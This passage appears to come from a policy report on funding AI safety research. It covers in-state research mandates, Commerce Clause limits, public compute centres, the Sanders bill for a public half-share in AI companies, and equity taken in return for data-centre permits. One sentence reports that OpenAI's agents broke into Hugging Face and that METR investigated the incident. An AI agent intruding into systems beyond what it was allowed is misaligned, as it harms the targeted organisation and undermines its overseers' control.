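Newsom had already asked state agencies how to require external safety evaluators at AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September. Location has some effect on inspection. California officials can get a court order to enter a building in California, but in Texas they would need the developer's consent or the help of the Texas courts. This matters for counting chips, but much less for testing a model, which an evaluator can do over the internet, or for reading records, which the developer can send.

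### Chips, staff and institutions

Researchers do not need to be near the chips they use. A scientist in San Francisco can run an experiment on chips in Indiana. A law that requires safety research "in the state" therefore has to specify whether the chips, the staff or the institutions that receive the money must be located there.

A rule that safety experiments must run on chips in the state is the easiest to meet and achieves the least. The owner of the reference campus could comply by moving its existing safety experiments there and sending other work elsewhere, without doing any new research. The state would gain no researchers, and the campus would use the same electricity for different work.

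A rule about staff would bring expertise into the state, but it would disrupt the research more than a rule about compute. If 200 researchers were paid $500,000 each, their pay would total $100 million a year, about an eighth of the $850 million cost of a tenth of the campus's compute. Dividing the team would be a bigger problem than the pay, because safety researchers are already scarce and some would resign rather than move. Developers that already employ their researchers in San Francisco would have to change little to comply with such a rule in California, but a great deal to comply with one in Indiana. The rule would also cover less of the work as AI agents take over more of the experiments, because an agent's only location is that of the chips it runs on.

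If the money goes to local institutions, the developer can keep its team together, and the state gains laboratories and trained people who don't depend on one company. But university researchers may have no access to the developer's best models, and a state with few specialists in AI safety can't quickly produce more by funding a department.

All three versions cause problems if other states copy them. If ten states each required a developer to spend 10% of its total compute on safety research within their borders, the developer would have no compute left for anything else. States can avoid this by accepting research done anywhere, because the same experiment can then count in all ten.

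A state can also drive research away by accident. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission to regulate large companies conducting substantial AI research and development in the state. A company could try to escape the commission by moving its researchers to Nevada. A legislature that wants to keep researchers close to its inspectors would do better to regulate companies based on their sales to residents than on where they do their research.

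### Brazil's oil research clause

Brazil's contracts with oil companies require them to spend 1% of the gross revenue from certain large fields on research, development and innovation. Under concession contracts, the duty applies only to fields for which the company owes the "special participation", an extra payment to the government when production or profit is high. Under production-sharing contracts, it applies only once a field reaches a set volume, according to Mayer Brown's *Brazil Energy Journal* (2022).

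The company can spend part of the money in its own laboratories or those of its affiliates. The rest goes to Brazilian companies and to universities and research institutes accredited by the national oil regulator, ANP. The split depends on the contract, but many older ones reserve at least half for accredited institutions. A resolution from ANP (2023) sets the rules for what spending counts. IBP (2022), the oil industry's association, also lists the expansion of local goods and services among the clause's purposes.

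IBP's *The RD&I Clause in the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2024) puts total funding since 1998 at more than 26 billion reais, about $5 billion at the exchange rate of early 2024. More than 170 institutions are accredited. The money has helped pay for a supercomputing centre in Salvador and for Sirius, a particle accelerator used by scientists in many fields. One of the regulator's training programmes reached 8,290 people between 1999 and 2015.

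This is good evidence that a government can make an industry pay for laboratories and training, but weaker evidence that the clause increased research, because the figures don't show what the companies would have spent without it. Petrobras, the state-controlled company that dominates Brazilian oil, had already run its own research centre since the 1960s. IBP also has an interest in the clause, which lets its members spend part of the money in-house.

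Much of the research serves the companies that pay for it. Exploration and production account for 56% of the projects authorised since 2016, and IBP's list of leading projects includes a Petrobras technology that increases a field's output, though the share of projects on digital technology, renewable energy and decarbonisation rose from 13% in 2017 to 28% in 2021. An AI developer with the same freedom would probably favour safety research that also improved its products.

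A similar clause would cost the reference campus much less than a 10% compute duty. If the campus earns $10.2 billion a year, as in the earlier examples, 1% of its revenue is $102 million. Half of that, $51 million a year, would be a large grant for a university's AI researchers. Revenue is easier to audit than the purpose of an experiment. However, a campus used only for training has no revenue of its own, so the state would have to assign it a share of the developer's revenue.

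Brazil has two advantages that an American state lacks. The oil is under its own land and waters, so a company that dislikes the clause can't pump it from somewhere else. Brazil is also a country, so it can favour its own universities without considering whether that burdens trade with another state.

A duty written into a contract may also be hard to update. IBP maintains that the government can't change a clause in a contract it has already signed, even by passing a law. A research clause in a 30-year agreement with a data centre could therefore hold the state to a 2027 definition of AI safety until 2057, unless the agreement let an agency revise it.

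### Why courts distrust in-state requirements

The dormant Commerce Clause is the main legal obstacle. A rule that safety research must take place in California could apply equally to Californian and Texan developers and still discriminate, because it would keep the work from laboratories in other states. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that would have made a grower pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its California plant. The court said it had treated laws forcing such work into the home state as "virtually *per se* illegal".

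A state has more freedom when it buys or sells in a market itself, under the market-participant exception. The Supreme Court had let South Dakota reserve the cement from its own plant for residents, and let Boston require that residents make up half the workforce on building projects it paid for. Alaska tried to extend the exception to timber. In 1980 it offered about 49 million board-feet from state land on condition that the buyer partly process the logs in Alaska before shipping them out, and it charged a much lower price in return. South-Central Timber sued the state. The company had no mill in Alaska and sold whole logs to Japan.

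Alaska lost *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984) in the U.S. Supreme Court. Four justices wrote that a state may favour its own people in the market where it trades, but may not use its power there to control a different market. Alaska sold timber but took no part in processing it. By the same reasoning, selling land or electricity to a data centre doesn't make a state a participant in AI research.

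Only four of the eight justices who took part signed that reasoning. Two others agreed that Congress hadn't authorised Alaska's condition, but would have left the market question to a lower court. Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He thought Alaska was using the low price to pay buyers to hire local workers, and could lawfully have done the same by subsidising mills or selling only to companies with a mill in Alaska. Lower courts have generally followed the four justices' reasoning, but a state would have a respectable argument for asking the present Supreme Court to reconsider it.

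A permit condition is harder to defend than Alaska's contract, because a state that issues permits is acting as a regulator rather than a seller. The state could still try to show that the condition serves a legitimate aim that no neutral rule would achieve. The obvious aim is inspection, but a court would probably answer that the state could demand records and remote access instead. Congress could authorise in-state research rules, but only in unmistakably clear terms, and in 1984 the justices noted that it had declined to do this for timber processing.

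### Versions that might survive

The legally safest way for a state to attract research is to subsidise it. The four justices in *Wunnicke* distinguished Alaska's condition from a direct subsidy because a buyer can refuse a subsidy and take its logs elsewhere. If an $850 million-a-year research programme cost 10% more to run locally, the state would have to offer at least $85 million a year. Such a subsidy would be lawful, but it would work against the goal of raising public money.

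A tax break is legally riskier than a cash grant. In *New Energy v. Limbach* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio tax credit that favoured ethanol made in Ohio, and said that a direct subsidy would ordinarily be allowed. Yet California and many other states give income-tax credits only for research done within their borders. These credits have survived partly because few people have both a reason and the legal standing to challenge them.

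A state could make its sales-tax exemption for servers conditional on local safety research. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption is worth an average of $360 million a year to the reference campus. Each percentage point of the campus's compute costs $85 million, so a developer that saw no benefit in the research would give it about four extra points at most to keep the exemption. Going from the present 3% to 10% would take seven points, and the developer would give up the exemption instead.

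A lease of state land is closer to Alaska's sale, but one difference could help the state. The four justices observed that Alaska was controlling what a buyer did after the sale was complete, whereas Boston had a continuing interest in its building projects. A landlord also has a continuing interest, but it leases land, and a term about where the tenant does its AI research applies to a different market.

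The state might do better to ask for its rent in compute, since the form of payment is part of the lease itself and the state could give the computing time to its own universities. The amount would need to bear some relation to the value of the land. If 1,000 acres would normally rent for $3 million a year, demanding 1% of the campus's compute, worth $85 million, would look like regulation rather than rent.

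The most promising form for a large programme is a safety-research duty that is neutral about location but includes a local option. The developer would have to do a minimum amount of safety research, anywhere in the country, and could meet part of that duty by supporting a public centre in the state. The law must give the same credit for supporting a centre in another state, such as Ohio. If an hour of computing given to a Californian centre counted as two hours, the law would again discriminate against research in other states.

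Courts could still strike down this version if its burden on trade clearly exceeded its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI bills could fail that test because they impose large costs on developers elsewhere. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. They also describe the case that helps the states most, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs. The law left farmers in other states free to change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there.

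A developer can't separate the compute behind its Californian sales as easily as a farmer can separate the pigs sold there. A duty based on total compute would also apply to chips in Texas, and some courts still strike down laws that control business wholly outside a state. California could reduce this risk by scaling the duty to its share of the developer's sales. If that share were a tenth, a 10% requirement would fall to 1% of total compute. The state would get less research, but the law would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

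Courts are also more lenient when a law favours a public body over all private companies alike. In *United Haulers v. Oneida-Herkimer* (2007), the Supreme Court let two New York counties require rubbish haulers to use a publicly owned processing plant. In 1994, it had struck down a similar rule that favoured a private plant. The analogy is imperfect because waste disposal is a traditional job of local government and AI research isn't. But the ruling suggests a state should send contributions to a public university rather than a local start-up.

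### Paying instead of doing the research

Some cities let property developers pay into a housing fund instead of building cheap flats, an arrangement known as payment in lieu. A state could similarly let AI developers contribute money or compute to a public research centre instead of doing the required safety research themselves. This would suit developers with small safety teams and put some of the research under independent control.

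Money is more flexible than compute credits, which are prepaid time on someone's servers, because it can pay for researchers as well as chips. But a legislature can divert money to something else more easily. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian report based on Politico, describes a plan by the company National Compute to give a federal science programme $100 million in compute credits, which researchers can't exchange for cash.

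The law must specify how to value donated compute. On the reference campus, an hour of H100-equivalent compute costs the owner about 69 cents. If the developer valued its hours at the $2 rental price used in the training-tax example, it could claim to have given $850 million while spending about $295 million. Counting chip-hours instead of dollars, as the model rule for safety research does, would prevent this. The centre should also be able to refuse hours that arrive at short notice or in blocks too small for a serious experiment.

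Developers' donations can compromise the research they fund. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A METR employee later told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, CalMatters reported. If all developers gave to one public pool and the state's centre chose the projects, investigators wouldn't need support from the company under investigation.

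### CalCompute and Empire AI

California has planned such a centre but has not built it. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. The law assigns its design to a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts, whose report is due by 1 January 2027. But the CalCompute section of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026.

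An independent group then formed a consortium of its own with the approval of the Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). It includes researchers from seven Californian universities and expects to finish the report on time. The project is seeking donations for the writing and research through a crowdfunding page, Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*. Since California can't fund the report, it is some way from being able to buy the chips.

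New York is further ahead. In 2024, Governor Hochul launched Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities and research institutes that share a computing centre at the University at Buffalo.

| | CalCompute | Empire AI |
|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Awaiting a design report | In use by researchers |
| State money | None in the 2026 budget | Up to $275 million pledged at launch |
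| Other money | Donations allowed if the University of California hosts it | More than $125 million pledged at launch |
| Computing hardware | None | About 100 H100 chips in its first machine, with larger ones planned |
| Safety research | Proposed as a use | No reserved share announced at launch |

Empire AI is small compared with frontier developers. If the reference campus holds the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, a 10% duty would cover 140,000 of them. Even at a hundred times the size of its first machine, Empire AI would have less than a tenth of that. Empire AI's capacity is enough for many experiments on smaller open-weight models, such as those in the automated-researchers study, but not for training a frontier model to see how it fails.

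Neither centre has safety as its main purpose. SB 53 calls for CalCompute to promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", and lists public-interest research and wider access to computing as its minimum tasks. The Government Operations Agency's report of 16 November recommends that independent researchers also use CalCompute to test advanced models and look for security risks. Daniel Romo, the consortium's director, supports this but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what communities need.

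The November report proposes funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million a year. At the reference campus's costs, that would keep about 1,600 H100-equivalents running, many more than Empire AI started with. But the surcharge would also make thorough audits more expensive, so a charge on revenue would be a better source. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, which improves its chances in the next budget.

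New York could use donated compute sooner. The state's new centre for evaluating advanced models is to be at Binghamton University, which is part of the State University of New York, a founding member of Empire AI. The centre's evaluators could presumably run tests on Empire AI's machines, though they would still need developers to give them access to the models.

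## The Sanders bill for a public half-share in AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would require every large AI company to give the federal government half its shares, including their voting rights. The public would become a part-owner of each company, with a say in which models it trains and when it releases them. A tax or a research duty leaves those decisions to the existing owners. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, had already proposed the basic idea, a tax that AI companies pay in shares instead of cash.

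### A tax paid in new shares

The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The bill counts four kinds of business as AI: data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. It would therefore cover chipmakers, the project company that owns the reference campus, and the developer that trains models there. The government would have votes in both the project company and the developer.

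A company would have to give the Treasury newly issued shares, not existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more. An investor who owned 10% would then own 5%, and the company would receive no money for the new shares. The rule would apply separately to each class of shares, so founders could not keep control by giving the government shares with fewer votes.

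Part of this tax recurs, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Whenever the company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must give the Treasury an equal number.

Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. By comparison, AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had almost two years to carry out its break-up in the 1980s. The bill would also bar any company engaged in other business from holding an AI company, which might force Microsoft and Amazon to sell their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

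A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

### From $7 trillion to $1,000 a person

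Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. With a population of about 342 million, the arithmetic is correct:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020.

That would use all the money, leaving none for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

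The $7 trillion figure is less certain, because the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* values a half-share in the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion, which would pay about $365 a person. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, half-shares in both would add only $1 trillion to the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses inside large technology groups, which have no market price of their own.

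The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, but the fund would own shares, not cash. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). To pay the government $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends, since private shareholders would receive the other half. All S&P 500 companies combined paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

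The fund could also sell shares. Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to, but the bill's text only rules out payments that would require a sale. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a later defence of the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect regular sales and think these would not weaken the fund's influence. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. It might still be the largest shareholder, but the first sale would end its guaranteed power to block a vote. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) points out that repeated sales could eventually leave the government with no revenue.

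Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would not lose any money it had spent, but the payments would shrink if share prices fell. If AI companies lost half their value, the $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

### Votes, board seats and information

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any shareholder resolution but could not pass its own if every private shareholder voted against it. Some private shareholders rarely vote, so the commission would usually win. It might elect a company's whole board, because directors at most American companies need only more votes than their rivals. Under the bill, the commission must seek as many seats as its shares allow.

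Those board seats matter more than the votes, because a board can decide on training runs and release dates, while shareholders do not ordinarily vote on either. Directors must normally serve the interests of the company and its shareholders. The bill would let the public's directors pursue five other goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could pursue these "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and no shareholder could sue them for it.

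Directors can also see safety tests and internal plans that a tax agency would never see. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list this access and the chance to act before harm occurs among the advantages of ownership over regulation. But the bill does not say what the directors may pass on to the commission, and it reserves no money for safety research.

The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but the public would learn less about what happens on company boards. An annual report must describe the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors", but a separate clause bars anyone on an AI company's board from being a commissioner. Taken literally, these clauses would leave the report with nothing to cover. Congress could easily correct this by requiring the report to cover the fund's directors instead.

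### Would a public owner choose slower development?

The bill does not rank its five goals, so the commission may put safety before profit but does not have to. A summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says a commissioner will have "AI safety expertise". The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former product manager could qualify after two years away from the industry.

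The dividend gives the commission little reason to oppose one company's delay. Suppose a six-month postponement cuts a developer's value from $1 trillion to $980 billion. The fund would lose $10 billion, and its annual payout would fall by $500 million, or about $1.50 a person. But a slowdown that halved the value of the whole industry would halve the payout, so the public would probably tolerate caution at one company more easily than a general halt.

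Owning half of every competitor could still help. An ordinary shareholder in OpenAI loses money if a safety delay sends customers to Anthropic, but the fund would recover part of that loss through its Anthropic shares. The commission could also end a race by voting for the same delay at both companies.

But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, since the fund's directors would have the same goals at every company. For AI safety, an effective ban may be the greater problem, because it would probably rule out an agreed release date, though it might allow a shared testing standard. Congress would have to add a safety exception if it wanted the commission to slow the whole industry.

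### What smaller stakes have produced

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a weaker form of public ownership, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", the Associated Press reported. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a 5% stake for the government. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* adds that Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $50 billion, and an annual payout of 5% of that amount would give each American about $7.

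Governor Gavin Newsom has also called for a national public equity fund, which a state cannot create. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national sovereign wealth fund. No formal fund exists, and an executive order cannot create one, according to Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Trump's advisers disagree about what to do with any AI shares. Fortune (2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children.

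Meanwhile, the administration has negotiated stakes company by company. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. That headline overstates the portfolio. When Cato's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* broke down the count, 15 deals had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced.

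The largest deal gave the government about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure chips (IBTimes UK, *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, 2026). By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). Selling the whole stake at that price would raise about $45 billion, or $130 for each American. But the government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gives it almost no control.

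By contrast, the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto certain decisions but pays no dividends. Avi-Yonah wants golden shares in the leading AI companies because he thinks control matters more than revenue. A veto over the release of a dangerous model would also cost investors much less than giving up half their shares.

| | Income | Say in decisions | Position in December 2026 |
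|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Half the votes, and board seats | Introduced, not passed |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A share of AI's growth for every citizen | Not specified | No fund |
| Trump's sovereign wealth fund | Investment returns | Not specified | No formal fund |
| Intel stake | Gains if the government sells | Very little | In government hands |
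| U.S. Steel golden share | None | Veto over some decisions | In force |

### The effect on investment

The strongest economic objection to the Sanders bill concerns the matching rule. Suppose a developer sells $30 billion of new shares to build data centres, and the investment adds X billion dollars to the company's value. The Treasury always keeps half the company, so the new investors' $30 billion must come entirely out of the private half. The earlier private shareholders gain:

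½X − 30.

They lose money unless the investment adds more than $60 billion, twice its cost. Borrowing has no such penalty, because a loan creates no shares for the Treasury to match.

This is probably how the bill would slow frontier AI most. It would particularly affect developers without profits to reinvest, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's AI business would face the same difficulty once Google could no longer invest its advertising profits in it. Start-ups would suffer before they owed any tax, because their investors would expect to lose half their shares once receipts passed $200 million.

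Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that any forecast of the effect on investment is speculative, and that AI is lucrative enough to withstand the tax. But their article describes "broad, but low-level, holdings" across the industry, and their reply is much more convincing for a 5% stake than for the bill's 50%.

### Who should control the companies

Wilkins and Tucker see public ownership mainly as a question of democracy, of whether people will have a meaningful say as a few companies change work and public debate. They criticise Trump for making his deals without public debate, but argue that public stakes are normal elsewhere, with governments holding shares in Volkswagen and Renault. Those examples show that a large company can work with a public shareholder, but they are less reassuring about safety, since the German state of Lower Saxony held 20% of Volkswagen's votes and two supervisory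 board seats while the company was cheating in diesel emissions tests.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) warns Sanders's supporters against creating powers that they would not want Trump to use. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the independent commission, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would be safer than private deals between a president and AI companies, in which they suspect companies would offer voluntary stakes in return for weaker regulation. That risk is a good reason to prefer a law to private deals, but the commission's independence may be fragile because recent Supreme Court decisions have strengthened the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

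A public owner may also be a poor regulator. DeHaven notes that the government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would have a conflict of interest, because any safety law that cut the companies' value by 10% would also cut the payments by about $100 a person. The bill's ban on commissioners owning AI shares guards against personal corruption but would not remove Congress's conflict. Avi-Yonah identifies an opposing pressure, which is that voters might blame the government for failing to stop AI from causing serious harm.

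Norway avoids much of this conflict by spreading its oil fund over thousands of companies and limiting its stake in any one to 10% of the votes. It also aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. Sanders's fund would hold half of each company in a single industry and pay out 5% a year. Spreading its money across more industries would make the payments safer, but to do that the commission would have to sell the shares that give it control.

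### Whether the tax is constitutional

The Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that seizing half a company's shares is a taking, whatever Congress calls it, and that the aim of controlling the companies makes this especially clear. If the courts agreed, the government would owe the shareholders the market value of what it took. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, which is about a year of federal spending.

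Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case shows that a government can accept payment in goods, but it is a weak precedent for this bill. Maryland took 10% of the packers' empty shells, which gave it no say in how they ran their businesses.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population, with an exception for income taxes. If the charge counted as a direct tax, residents and companies in West Virginia, which has about 0.5% of the country's people, would have to supply about $35 billion of AI shares, whether they owned that many or not. The bill tries to avoid this by describing the charge as an excise, a tax on an activity. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a challenge but think the rule's scope is far from certain. The matching rule looks more like an excise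 than the initial 50% does, because it applies when a company issues shares, while the initial 50% applies merely because the company exists.

### Why a state cannot copy the bill

The direct-tax rule binds only Congress, but a state would face the same objection about taking property, and it would also lack power over the companies' shares. The state where a company is incorporated, which is Delaware for OpenAI and Anthropic, decides how the company issues shares and what its directors owe its shareholders. Sanders's bill overrides company charters and state corporate law. Congress can do this because federal law prevails over state law, but California has no such authority over a Delaware company.

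Delaware could change its law, but developers could then reincorporate in Nevada or Texas. The Sanders bill guards against a similar escape by treating many companies that move abroad as American for tax purposes. A state has no comparable way to keep a company that reincorporates elsewhere.

A state would also have to limit its tax to the portion of the company's business fairly attributable to that state. If California accounted for a tenth of a developer's sales, a 50% tax would give it 5% of the company, too little to block a vote. Without that limit, two states could not both apply the bill. Each would demand half the company, and the company would have to match every share it issued to one state with a new share for the other, without end.

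A state could buy shares on the open market, as Steyer's Golden State fund might have done. But a year's revenue from the California token tax in the earlier example, $2 billion, would buy only 0.2% of a company worth $1 trillion. To get a larger stake without paying for it, the state would need to offer the developer something in return, such as a permit.

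## Public equity in exchange for a state permit

A state that wants shares in return for a permit must first decide which company should issue them. The applicant is often a project company, whose shares would give the state a claim on rental income but no vote on model training. Shares in the AI developer could carry such a vote, but the developer may not have applied for a permit.

A project on public land in Texas shows how far apart the two companies can be. Texas Tech University System rents the land to Fermi SPE, a company that the energy developer Fermi set up for the project, under a *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025). AJ Bell's *Fermi shares jump on first binding Matador lease agreement* reports that a second Fermi subsidiary has agreed to lease a data centre there to a subsidiary of TensorWave, a cloud company. TensorWave's customers will decide what to train, and at least three contracts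 separate them from the university.

The gap is smaller when a developer builds for itself, as Meta often does, because the state could ask the parent company for shares. But the state would get only a small stake in exchange for one campus's permit. In the earlier example, the developer of the reference campus would give up at most about $850 million to avoid a six-month delay. If the developer were worth $1 trillion, that would be a 0.085% stake, far too small to influence its board.

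### A model statute

No state or local bill appears to offer a data-centre permit in exchange for shares. Bridges (2026) reviewed more than 700 policies in *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. Public ownership was not among the four main trends the review found, which were fewer incentives, more moratoria, stricter zoning and more intervention by states.

The closest proposal is AI Now Institute's *Enable Partial Ownership or Carried Shares of Profit Provisions*. It recommends that communities near a data centre become part-owners of its infrastructure if they ask to. They would negotiate this in a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money or services to its neighbours. Free shares or interest-free loans would protect them from losses. The institute cautions that this may work only where a community already has an organisation that can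 manage the payments. Its example, the Morongo Band of Mission Indians in California, part-owns a transmission line rather than a data centre.

Residents could also receive a share of data-centre tax revenue without the public owning equity. In Heatmap's *The Case for a Data Center Dividend* (2026), Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours building data centres, suggests that counties use this revenue to pay residents a dividend. He takes the idea from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays Alaskans a yearly sum. Counties would first fund schools, public safety and infrastructure, then distribute the remainder as cash, scholarships or credits against tax and utility bills.

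The following statute is hypothetical:

1. A data centre of 100 megawatts or more needs a state siting permit.
2. To get the permit, the project company gives a state fund 5% of its ownership. Issuing more shares later cannot reduce the state's percentage.
3. The state pays none of the construction costs and owes nothing if the company fails.
4. The company cannot shrink its profit by overpaying its affiliates for loans and services, or by charging them too little rent.
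5. A developer that rents more than half of the computing power must let a state observer, without a vote, attend board meetings on the safety of its models.

The second and third clauses follow mining law. The fifth tries to give the state some access to the company that trains the models.

### How Norway and mining countries take a share

Norway has held direct shares in oil and gas licences since 1985. A licence lets a group of companies explore and produce in one area of the seabed. If the state holds 20% of a licence, it pays 20% of the cost of wells and platforms and receives 20% of the oil and gas. A state-owned company, Petoro, manages these shares. The state's net cash flow from them rose from about 59 billion kroner in 2020 to 528 billion in 2022, when gas prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

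Norway's share does little to discourage private investment because Norway pays a fifth of the costs in return for a fifth of the income. A state that took a 5% share of the reference campus on the same terms would have to contribute $2.2 billion of the $44 billion capital cost, or less if the project company borrowed most of the money. It would also share in any losses.

Many mining countries prefer a free carried interest, a share in a project that the state receives without paying for it. Ghana takes 10% of mining operations on these terms, and Tanzania at least 16%. The private owners pay the state's part of the costs, so some projects that would otherwise go ahead no longer make sense. Suppose a mine costs $1 billion and its future income is worth $1.05 billion today. If the state takes 10% for nothing, the owners' part is worth $945 million, less than they spent. In general, where the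 owners put up all the money, a free share f stops any project worth less than:

cost ÷ (1 − f).

For a 5% share, the project must be worth at least 5.3% more than it costs.

A free share may also produce little income. A mine can spend years repaying loans before it pays a dividend, and its owners can move profit elsewhere. Polimetrics' *What Do Communities Actually Get From a Data Center?* warns that a data centre's reported profit is just as easy to reduce through loans within a corporate group, depreciation schedules and the prices that companies in the group charge each other (transfer pricing). The fourth clause of the model statute is meant to prevent this, but the state would need accountants who could challenge a large company's books.

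### Whether a data centre's profit belongs to its site

Public shares work well for oil because much of the profit depends on where the oil is. If a barrel costs $20 to produce and sells for $70, the state can take most of the $50 difference and the company will still want to drill.

A data centre's profit comes mainly from chips, models and customers, and the chips can go almost anywhere. The site contributes power, land and climate. Electricity costs the reference campus about $585 million a year, so a site with power at half the usual price would save it about $290 million. If the state took more than that much a year, the developer would earn more at an ordinary site.

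Alaska's North Slope is one of the more plausible sources of location-bound profit. It has large supplies of natural gas that nobody buys and an average temperature below freezing, according to KYUK's *Alaska's North Slope proposed as home for massive AI data center* (2026). But the site is remote and untested. Its network links may be too slow for some uses, and the wait for gas turbines can reach seven years. A proposed pipeline could also bring the gas to other buyers, which would raise its price.

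At present, speed may be worth more than cheap power. Opening six months earlier gives the reference campus a one-time extra profit of $850 million. But this advantage disappears when other states can connect data centres just as quickly, whereas an oil field can keep its advantage for decades. A state that can offer speed should therefore ask for a large upfront payment instead of a permanent share.

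### Alaska's lease

In November 2026 Alaska approved a 50-year lease of about 715 acres on the North Slope to STAK Energy, which plans a data-centre campus with its own gas power plant of one to three gigawatts. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *STAK Energy Corporation ADL 422741 Preliminary Decision* (2026) shows that STAK had applied a year earlier. The state will charge rent, to be set by appraisal, and a fee based on how much electricity the campus produces and uses, according to KNBA's *Alaska approves 50-year land lease for large natural gas-powered data center*. The fee would grow with computing, much as Virginia's electricity tax does, but the state gets no shares.

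Shares in STAK would give Alaska little influence over AI. Juneau Independent reports that STAK intends to sell power to large computing companies and will not run data centres itself. The company expects the project to cost more than $10 billion. The state's figure of $500 million covers initial site development.

The state received more than 1,200 comments on the plan, most of them opposing it. Some commenters doubted that STAK could pay for the project, and the department replied that it had no duty to conduct a general investigation of the company's finances. A state that accepted shares as payment would need such an investigation, since the shares would be worthless if the project failed. STAK still needs a federal wetlands permit and a state air permit before it can build, and opponents could challenge the lease in court.

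### New Mexico's bonds

In New Mexico, Doña Ana County agreed to take legal ownership of Project Jupiter, a planned campus of four AI data centres with their own power supply, without a right to its profits. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the county would acquire the campus through $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds and lease it back to the company for up to 30 years, after which the company would take it over.

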